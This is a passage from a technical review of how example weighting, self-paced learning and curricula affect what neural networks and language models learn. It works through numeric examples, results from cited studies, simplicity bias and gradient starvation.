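The last term does not depend on the parameters, so for a fixed $\lambda$, self-paced learning is ordinary training with each example's loss capped at $\lambda$. An example whose loss is above the cap has no influence on training, because a small change in the parameters leaves its contribution unchanged. This makes the method robust to extreme outliers, but it also removes the influence of correct examples that the model fits badly.

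Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved a more general version. Take any rule $v^*(\ell)$ that lowers the weight as the loss rises. Alternating between reweighting and refitting then minimises the sum of

$$F(\ell) = \int_0^{\ell} v^*(u)\,du$$

Because the weight falls as the loss rises, the curve $F$ flattens and lies on or below each of its tangent lines. Each refit minimises the sum of these tangents, an upper bound on the true total, so the total cannot rise from one round to the next. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) pointed out that this alone does not establish where the algorithm ends up. It proved that the algorithm converges to critical points under weak conditions. The objective is locally flat at these points, but they can still be far from the best solution.

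Suppose the data are six 0s and four 10s. The model is a single estimate $m$, the loss is $(x-m)^2$, and $\lambda = 25$, so the algorithm ignores every number more than 5 away from $m$.

If the model starts at 10, the tens have a loss of 0 and the zeros have a loss of 100. The algorithm drops the six zeros, refits to the four tens and stays at 10. The total capped loss is $6 \times 25 = 150$ at 10 but only $4 \times 25 = 100$ at 0, so 0 is the better fit even under the method's own objective.

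If the zeros are correct, this is a minimal case of entrenchment in which the current estimate is the prior belief. A model that started at 10 would stay there even if the data contained a million zeros and a single ten.

Raising $\lambda$ above 100 brings every point back, and the estimate moves to the mean, 4. Each point's loss is then 16 or 36, so all ten stay in. The estimate stays at 10 for every threshold between 25 and 100, so a schedule that stopped at 99 would have left it unchanged.

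The estimate of 4 may not be an improvement, since the right answer is 0 if the tens are recording errors and 10 if the zeros are. Including every point only ensures that each one influences the estimate. It does, however, let the model move away from its earlier estimate. If the developer now lowers $\lambda$ back to 25, the algorithm keeps the zeros, drops the tens and settles at 0.

Kumar and colleagues took two precautions that would have prevented the trap. They ran two rounds on all the data before any selection, which in this example would start the model at 4. They also set the first threshold high enough to keep more than half the examples. Both precautions favour the majority, so they would not help if six wrong zeros outnumbered four correct tens. Kumar and colleagues call a set of examples easy if one model can fit all of it, so a group of mutually consistent errors can also count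 as easy.

### Soft weights

A soft rule lowers an example's weight gradually. Meng and colleagues analyse several, including a linear rule and two that they derive from logarithmic and exponential penalties in statistics. The last two give full weight below $\lambda$ and a shrinking weight above it, and a constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. Applied to the ten numbers with $\lambda = 25$, the rules settle at these estimates:

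| Rule | Weight when $\ell < \lambda$ | Weight when $\ell \ge \lambda$ | Estimate from a start at 10 | Estimate from a start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $1$ | $0$ | 10 | 0 |
| Linear | $1 - \ell/\lambda$ | $0$ | 10 | 0 |
| Exponential, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $1$ | $e^{-\alpha(\ell-\lambda)}$ | 9.99 | 0.004 |
| Logarithmic, $\alpha = 1$ | $1$ | $\frac{1+\alpha\lambda}{1+\alpha\ell}$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
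| Equal weights | $1$ | $1$ | 4 | 4 |

The linear rule lowers the weight gradually as the loss approaches the threshold, but still discards every example above it. The exponential rule never assigns a weight of zero, but it gives a loss of 100 a weight of only 0.0006, so the six zeros barely change the estimate.

Under the logarithmic rule, each zero starts with a weight of 0.26. This moves the estimate from 10 to 7.2, where the zeros have smaller losses and therefore larger weights. The next estimates are 5.8 and 4.7, and the model settles near 2.2 wherever it starts. However, the tens always keep some weight. If they are errors, a hard rule with a good start gives exactly 0, while the logarithmic rule is off by about 2.2.

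A developer who trusts the starting belief and expects gross errors in the data has reason to choose a hard rule. If the belief may be wrong, a rule whose weights shrink slowly is safer. A nominally soft rule can still act as a filter, so it is worth calculating the weight it gives to a typical example that contradicts the belief.

Meng and colleagues also tested the hard rule on 91,223 online videos. They labelled a video with a concept if the concept's name appeared in its title or description, so many labels were wrong. Plain self-paced learning slightly improved the precision of the top five results compared with training on everything, from 0.782 to 0.793. But it lowered mean average precision, which reflects the whole ranking, from 0.469 to 0.414.

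They then added a belief from outside the model by grouping the videos by topic and requiring higher weights for groups whose descriptions were closer to the concept. This raised the two measures to 0.889 and 0.533, which made the same method the best of the six they compared. The model's own losses had been a poor guide to which labels to trust.

### Choosing a schedule

A schedule sets how fast the weights change and their final values. Kumar and colleagues raised the threshold by 30% each round until it admitted every example. In the example with ten numbers, six such increases raise $\lambda$ from 25 to 121, and the model is no longer stuck. Toborek and colleagues, who ordered sentences by text statistics, expanded the available data with the square root of the training step, so about half the data were available after a quarter of the curriculum phase.

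Zhang and colleagues sorted web text by score into ten groups of equal size and compared several ways of dividing the training budget among them. Linear pacing gives each group the same number of tokens, so it changes only the order. Inverse quadratic pacing gives group $i$, counted from 0 at the lowest score, a share proportional to $(10-i)^2$. The lowest-scoring group then receives 26% of the tokens and the highest-scoring group 0.26%. This schedule almost removes the highest-scoring tenth of the data, even though it looks like a choice about speed.

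A curriculum that ends by including every example finishes by training the model on the original problem, whereas a permanent filter changes that problem. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, showed that under mild conditions an ideal curriculum changes the path toward the best solution but not the solution itself. Selective DPO, the method Gao and colleagues used to drop the hardest preference pairs, is a permanent filter.

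The distinction is less clear for language models because they usually see most of their training text only once. If a developer sorts the text by score and trains on it from start to finish, the model sees every document, but the last stage contains only the highest-scoring ones. Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum as ending on the full mixture, so this method doesn't meet their definition. Training on sorted text first and then on randomly ordered text comes closer to it.

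### What curricula do for language models

A model trained on sorted text can look better at an early checkpoint because the order helped or because it has not yet reached the worst documents. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations in a comparison of more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each of three curricula that peaked early, they shuffled the text used up to the peak and trained a new model on it. The new models beat those trained on a random sample of all the text, so part of the benefit came from selection. But they did worse than the models that saw the same text in sorted order, so order also contributed.

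In the more successful settings, the curricula matched the best score from random ordering in 18–45% fewer training steps, but their lead often shrank by the end of training. The most lasting gains came from training on sorted text first and then on randomly ordered text. This raised average benchmark accuracy by up to 3.5% over random ordering throughout, and in an extended run the lead was still about 3.1% after 100 billion tokens.

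Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for longer and found that the effects of data order faded as models got larger. They trained open Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, changing only the order of a fixed set of text samples. They sorted the samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs.

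In models of up to 160 million parameters, training on data in random order, but not in sorted order, led to a sign of saturation in the final layer late in training. This layer converts the model's internal state into word predictions. The difference nearly vanished at 410 million parameters, and there was no evidence that it returns at 1 billion.

This does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose warm-up still gave a 2% gain at 3 billion parameters. Elgaar and Amiri focused on training stability, and the two studies used different text and mostly different scores. But the Pythia results give little reason to expect that sorting by word statistics will stabilise large models.

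Order also affected particular skills. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its gain.

Sorting by the scores also changed the mixture of sources over time. Sorting by frequency put more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore attribute the effects to the orderings as a whole and do not claim that linguistic difficulty caused them.

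*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, has a similar problem. Its developers compared two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. In the run where ordinary text was sorted by vocabulary complexity, prediction of code improved from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte (lower is better) and prediction of mathematics from 0.97 to 0.94, but three general benchmarks got worse by 0.03 to 0.09. The developers had also removed documents with extreme scores from the sorted run, so the comparison does not separate the effect of sorting the text from the effect of removing documents.

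Results for later stages of training are just as mixed. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which trains models on worked solutions, found that a schedule that adapted to the model worked best, followed by easy to hard, random order, and hard to easy. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested several model families on synthetic deduction problems and found no consistent advantage over random order in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

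*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found that its curriculum mainly improved stability. At three of the four steps the paper details, random order reached about the same or a better best score. At the remaining step, random order averaged 0.142 over all passes, against 0.215 for the curriculum. A developer who can test every checkpoint and keep the best would gain little from this curriculum.

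### Measuring transfer between levels of difficulty

In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) tried to explain why the results vary. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic mathematics problems (iGSM) and programming problems (KodCode). They compared an easy-to-hard schedule, random sampling, and a mixture that replaced half of each easy-to-hard stage with random examples. The last column of the table shows the results of an adaptive method they developed afterwards.

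| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easy to hard | Mixture | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Blank cells | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 | 0.231 |
| iGSM | Reasoning steps | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 | 0.428 |
| KodCode | Pass rate of a GPT model | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 | 0.619 |

The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles, and the curriculum's lead over random order on it is probably real. The other tests had only 200 problems each. Random order's lead of 0.027 on KodCode is about five problems, which is less than the sampling error of a single score. The evidence that a curriculum can do worse than random order is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can do better.

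Their explanation concerns how training on one level of difficulty affects another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the average loss $L_i$ on level $i$. A training step of size $\eta$ on level $j$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_j$. For a small step, the loss on level $i$ then changes by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i^{\top} g_j$$

The loss on level $i$ falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and rises if they point in opposing ones. Ding and Ye divide this change by the change that a step on level $i$ itself would produce, and call the ratio Relative Transfer:

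$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^{\top} g_j}{g_i^{\top} g_i}$$

A value of 1 means training on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as training on level $i$ does. A value between 0 and 1 means it helps less, and a negative value means it hurts.

In the final stage of the Sudoku curriculum, the hardest puzzles transferred strongly to all the easier levels, so training only on hard puzzles kept improving performance on the rest. Transfer was much weaker on iGSM and KodCode, where a final stage with only hard problems did little for the easier ones. This would explain why mixing in other levels helped on iGSM.

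The adaptive method estimates these ratios every 25 steps, using eight examples from each level. It trains more on the current level when transfer from it is strong, and otherwise returns to the levels that benefit least. It scored highest on all three tasks. It also beat the best fixed schedule on three larger models, by 1.8 to 20.8 percentage points. This supports the explanation, although there were only three tasks and the gain over random order on KodCode is again small.

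The ratio also depends on the gradients' lengths, since it equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients multiplied by the length of $g_j$ divided by the length of $g_i$. If the hard level's gradient is three times as long as the easy level's and they meet at 60 degrees, transfer is 1.5 from hard to easy and 0.17 from easy to hard. An easy level that the model has nearly mastered has a short gradient, so a high ratio for transfer to that level may partly mean that little remains to learn there.

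The same calculation works for any two groups of examples. A developer could measure transfer from examples that agree with a belief to a small set of verified cases that contradict it. A negative value would mean each training step on the agreeing examples makes the model worse on the contradicting cases.

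## Checking whether the weights change what a network learns

The covariance identity gives the composition of the weighted data, but not how much the weighting changes the trained model. A network large enough to fit every example may reach nearly the same solution under any weights, if training lasts long enough and no weight is zero.

### Why the effect can fade

A weight multiplies an example's loss, so it matters only while that loss is above zero. The 100 identical cases in the earlier calculation always leave some loss because their labels conflict. When inputs differ, however, a large network can usually memorise every label, including the wrong ones, and all the losses shrink toward zero.

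Many boundaries can separate the same training data, so the weights might still decide which one the model picks. A model with a single input $x$ shows why they eventually don't. It computes a score $ax + b$ and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The training set has one positive example at $x = 1$ and one negative example at $x = -1$, with weights $w_+$ and $w_-$. Under an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual loss once a model fits its examples well, the total is

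$$w_+\,e^{-(a+b)} + w_-\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

For any fixed $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\ln(w_+/w_-)$, which puts the boundary at

$$x = -\frac{\ln(w_+/w_-)}{2a}$$

If the positive example has 256 times the weight of the negative one, the boundary lies at $-0.55$ when $a = 5$, more than halfway from 0 to the negative example. A larger $a$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising it. At $a = 50$ the boundary is at $-0.055$, and as $a$ grows it approaches 0, where equal weights would put it for any $a$.

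This midpoint is the *maximum-margin* boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples are, not on how many copies of them the data contain.

The boundary approaches its limit very slowly. With a constant step size, $a$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the boundary's displacement roughly squares the number of steps needed.

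For the squared loss, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a different argument, which starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. Whatever the weights, each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label exactly, so every weighting that achieves a perfect fit ends at the same parameters.

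Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, and for weights that change during training as long as each one settles above zero. The hard rule of self-paced learning can break that condition.

### Experiments with large weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019) ran the first direct tests on practical networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs rose with the relative weight on dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), no clear relation remained.

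On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Among runs with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness. Still, changing the weights did not visibly cause more disagreement than changing the random starting point.

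The effect lasted longer in BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but models with extreme weights needed more than 100 before their predictions settled. A developer who stopped at the usual point would have seen a strong effect from the weights.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect. The one-input model shows why, since the boundary stays at $-0.55$ if a penalty stops $a$ at 5 or if training ends at that point. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

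A developer who relies on L2 therefore has two settings that together determine the strength of the weighting, and no principled way to choose one given the other. Zhai and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, a penalty matters only if it is large enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They also flipped 5% of the labels, expecting that the weights might have more effect when the labels were noisy. The weights still made little difference, because the network fitted the flipped labels too.

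A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), found that networks classifying cats and dogs under different weights converged by about epoch 230. Vo also trained two models on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A small neural network separated the crescents completely under any weights. A logistic regression can only draw a straight line, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs.

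### Effects on speed and order

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for these results. For a linear model on separable data, with every weight between $1/M$ and $M$ before rescaling, they showed that after $t$ steps the model's direction differs from the maximum-margin direction by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

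$n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $p^*$ is how much each example contributes to determining the best boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so their influence on the bound vanishes as $\log t$ grows.

Before then, the weights can speed training up or slow it down. The KL term is smallest when the weights match $p^*$, which puts most of the weight on examples close to the boundary. Weighting by agreement often puts more weight on examples far from the boundary, since those tend to be the ones that agree most with the model. This suggests slower progress but doesn't prove it, because the formula is an upper bound.

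For data that a linear model cannot fully separate, Xu and colleagues split the problem into two parts. The weights eventually stop mattering in the separable part, but they permanently determine the solution in the part with unavoidable errors. For neural networks that do separate the data, Xu and colleagues showed that the margin approaches the same maximum under any positive weights as the penalty on the parameters shrinks toward zero.

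Later work has kept the main result and refined its conditions. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that the limit is the same for all weights between two positive constants. The choice of optimiser can matter more than the weights. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that Adam, a widely used optimiser, approaches the same boundary as gradient descent if a small constant in its formula stays fixed, but approaches a boundary based on a different measure of distance if that constant is zero.

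Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied networks that learn which of two treatments suits a patient, with more weight given to patients who did well on the treatment they received. Strictly positive weights changed the path of training but not the maximum-margin problem that training approaches.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) study why weights help early in training. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 examples of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it improved on all three distinctions together by about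 step 70.

In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the labels. A tenfold imbalance makes the distinction between the rare classes about 3.2 times weaker than the one between the common classes, so the network takes about 3.2 times as long to learn it. Suitable weights cancel this difference, although training eventually reaches the same solution without them. Conversely, a low weight on contrary cases should make the model learn them later, and it might not learn them at all if training stopped early.

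### When weights keep their effect

Language models' losses rarely reach zero, because several different words can reasonably follow the same text. In this respect, their training data resemble the 100 identical cases with conflicting labels. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the effect of weighting can be. Its models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 26.25 billion tokens of general text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Two of the runs used identical data, but one gave the mathematics twice the weight of the general text after a warm-up period.

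Doubling the weight raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4 to 32.3, which could be chance because there was only one run with each weight. Higher weights raised the GSM8K score further but eventually lowered the MMLU score.

Limited capacity also preserves the effect, but it can change the weight that a developer needs. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a network. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rarer class, $\pi_-$ the share of the other, and $\delta$ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. For squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

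$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

With a 20% minority and ample data, $\delta$ is close to 0 and the weight is 4, the usual ratio of class sizes. With only five examples per input, the weight rises to 7. With 2.5 or fewer, no finite weight equalises the errors. Smaller samples of face photographs also needed larger weights. In theory, the best weighting in this intermediate regime also had lower error than discarding examples from the larger class, so Byrd and Lipton's suggestion to subsample rather than reweight applies mainly to networks that fit every training example.

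A weight of exactly zero keeps its effect even in networks that train until they fit every example. If the removed example was one of those nearest the boundary, the boundary moves. A permanent filter is therefore riskier for contrary cases than a low weight, because the network will eventually learn a case with a weight of 0.1 but never trains on one with a weight of 0.

The distinction matters less in short runs. In theory, even the exponential rule's weight of 0.0006 doesn't change the final boundary on separable data, but almost any real run would end long before an example with that weight had much influence. Most language-model training makes few passes over its data, so agreement weights are likely to matter there.

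### Weighting during training or adjusting afterwards

Even when weights change the model, training with them may not be the best way to get the intended result. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays. It assumed that missing a case of pneumonia was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and compared two ways of using that assumption.

In the first, they trained a network with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other label. In the second, they trained the same kind of network without weights and then adjusted its predictions. If the network gives class $y$ a probability $q_y$, the adjusted prediction is

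$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

With two classes, a 2% probability of pneumonia becomes 67%, which minimises the expected weighted loss if the 2% figure is right.

They used 91,324 X-rays with one label each, trained for 40 epochs, and repeated each experiment five times. They also tried other diagnoses, weights inversely proportional to each diagnosis's frequency, and two standard sets of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the average of the best results in each run. The loss is the weighted loss on test images (lower is better), and the score is the weighted value of correct final answers (higher is better).

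| Emphasis | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare diagnoses (inverse frequency) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
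| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training did worse in every case on the loss it was minimising. For pneumonia, it did worse at every epoch of every run. The evidence is weakest for infiltration, where the ranges of the two methods overlap. Differences in the final answers were smaller, and for two diagnoses there were none.

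The adjustment was essential. Without it, the unweighted network's predictions had a higher weighted loss than those of the network trained with weights.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating choosing, which turns a probability into an output, from learning, which finds the features that distinguish one X-ray from another. The weights are right for choosing, but they can weaken the gradients that drive learning. Under 99:1 weights, the best output is 96% for an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Confusing the two barely increases the loss, so training pushes only weakly toward features that would distinguish them. With equal weights, the best outputs are 20% and 50%, and confusing them increases the loss much more.

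This account may be incomplete for pneumonia. As the paper notes, weighting makes learning more valuable at extreme probabilities. Because only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, many of the probabilities must have been very low.

Noise is another possible cause. Weighting 0.3% of the roughly 64,000 training images at 99 to 1 reduces the effective sample to about 3,500, by the standard formula $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because the unadjusted predictions did worse than weighted training. That comparison does not rule out noise, since the unadjusted predictions had a different target. Both explanations are reasons to adjust the predictions after training.

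The weights in these experiments reflect how serious each kind of error is, with missing pneumonia treated as worse than a false alarm. They don't reflect how trustworthy a label is or whether it agrees with a belief, so the results don't directly test weighting by agreement.

The adjustment formula also applies to beliefs about labels. In the 100 cases, doubling B's weight after training gives the same 57.1% as training with the doubled weight. If an audit later finds the belief was wrong, the developer can set the weight back to 1 without retraining.

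In principle, a developer can also undo weights used in training by dividing the network's output probabilities by those weights and rescaling so they sum to one, unless any weight was zero. Both calculations need reasonably accurate probabilities, which a network that has memorised its training labels may not give. A language model has too many possible responses to adjust one by one, but a developer can sample several and reweight the probability of choosing each one.

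### Running the comparison

To check a planned weighting, a developer can train one model with it and another with equal weights, keeping the data, starting parameters and optimiser settings the same. The planned weights should average 1, because otherwise they also change the size of the training steps. A third run with the weights reversed, so that low weights become high, also helps. If even this run ends up close to the others, the weights have little lasting effect. Each comparison needs several random seeds, because networks that Byrd and Lipton trained with the same weighting often made different predictions.

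The developer should save checkpoints throughout training and test them on contrary cases with verified labels, as well as on ordinary ones. If a gap between the runs opens early and closes as the training loss on the downweighted examples approaches zero, the weights have mainly changed the order of learning, and their effect depends on when training stops. If the gap remains and that loss stays high, the weights are still keeping the network from fitting those examples.

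The last step is to apply the weights to the outputs of the model trained without them. If the adjusted model does as well as the one trained with weights, adjustment is the better choice, because it leaves the evidence against the prior belief in the training data. Weighted training may still work better if the low-weight examples are mostly errors that the unweighted model has memorised, since adjusting its outputs cannot remove what it learned from those errors.

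## Favouring easy examples and what models over-learn from them

The examples a network fits first are usually those that a simple rule explains. A developer who favours low-loss examples therefore favours that rule and takes weight away from the examples where it fails. Networks already lean toward simple rules when every example has equal weight, so this weighting strengthens that tendency.

### Simplicity bias

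*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers often cite it to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They give the example of a classifier that must tell white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for most pictures but fails on polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too but needs a more complicated decision boundary.

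To make this precise, they built artificial datasets in which each input coordinate is a separate feature. They call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece to separate the classes, while a "five-slab" feature needs four because its classes alternate across five bands.

One dataset had a linear feature and 49 more complex "five-slab" features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers replaced some features in the test data with random values, which broke their link with the label. Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 others left their predictions unchanged. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the linear one.

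Experiments with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature remained perfect. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. They scored 98.4–99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. These examples were not enough to make the networks learn a better rule.

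Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer shows this bias on a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and analysed it more fully for such networks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. In ordinary photographs or text, simple and complex features are rarely so easy to separate.

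### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation of how a feature learned early keeps others from developing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

With the usual cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label, each example's gradient is scaled by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5. Suppose the network learns feature A early, which raises $p$ to 0.99 on the examples that A explains. The scaling factor for those examples falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. The same factor applies to every feature in an example, so feature B also loses most of its gradient from those examples, even if the network has learned nothing about B.

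Pezeshki and colleagues define the effect by its result. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, which measures how strongly the network's output can respond to it, and let $z_j^*$ be the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making feature $i$ stronger provably weakens the network's response to feature $j$ when the two features overlap slightly in the examples and one is stronger than the other. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is nearly linear in its parameters, and only two classes.

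In a small demonstration, a network was trained on two classes of points that required a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow gap, made the network ignore one of the two axes. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

They also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group. They then replaced the usual penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the squared outputs. This stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already fits still contribute some gradient. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%.

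The information needed to classify blond men was therefore already in the training data. However, the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits they tuned the penalty on the test environment. A developer who doesn't know which group to check may not find settings that work as well.

Starvation can also help a network generalise. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a network that learns chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows works for every game in the book, so the network can minimise the loss without learning chess. But if new games also had arrows, relying on them would keep the network from fitting accidental patterns in the book's games. A developer who favours easy examples is assuming that the simple cues in them will also hold in new data.

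### How weighting removes the pressure to learn a better rule

Suppose a network is training on 1,000 examples with two features. Feature A agrees with the label in 950 of them and contradicts it in the other 50. Feature B always agrees with the label but is harder to learn, and so far the network has learned only A. The best it can do is give the label A indicates a probability of 95%.

Each of the 950 agreeing examples then pushes toward B with a strength of 0.05, and each of the 50 contrary cases does so with a strength of 0.95. Each group's total is 47.5, so the contrary cases supply half the pressure to learn B, even though they are only 5% of the data.

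The contrary cases are also the first that a low-loss rule would discard, since their loss is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the others. Discarding them immediately halves the pressure toward B. The rest fades as training continues, because no remaining example contradicts A. When the network gives A's answer a probability of 99.9%, the 950 remaining examples push toward B with a total strength of 0.95.

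More generally, let $w$ be the weight of each contrary case, and let the other examples keep a weight of 1. Once A fits the weighted data as well as it can, the total push toward B is $1900w/(19+w)$:

| Weight of contrary cases | Probability of A's answer | Total push toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 181 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10 |
| 0 | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |

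The push toward B is almost proportional to the weight. With enough training, a network might still learn B when $w$ is 0.1. It might also memorise the 50 contrary cases, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did with theirs. The push toward B then disappears even with full weights.

The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to a program that compresses its training data. The program must store a rule and the information needed to recover the labels that the rule doesn't predict. A complex rule takes extra space, so it is worth storing only if it saves more space than that on the labels. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grow, and networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark shifted as predicted.

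In the example above, A leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label. If B took 10,000 more bits to store than A, it would make up the difference after about 35,000 examples. With a weight of 0.1 on the contrary cases, B saves only 0.045 bits per example and needs about 220,000 examples. With a weight of 0, B never makes up the difference. Nobody can look up how many bits a feature takes in a real network, but the calculation shows that a weighting can delay the change of rule by far more than you would expect from the small share of affected examples.

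### Where the bias appears outside artificial data

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even when the groups are equally common and the data contain no obvious shortcut. The gaps can widen simply because one group is more complex for the model, so balancing the number of examples from each group would not correct the problem.

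Language models also learn simple patterns first. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models' early predictions track how common each word is, and that models soon develop a component that predicts each word from the one before. It also raises the possibility that models learn these patterns first because they are frequent, rather than because they are simple. If so, weights should have considerable influence over which features a model learns, because giving an example more weight is like showing it to the model more often.

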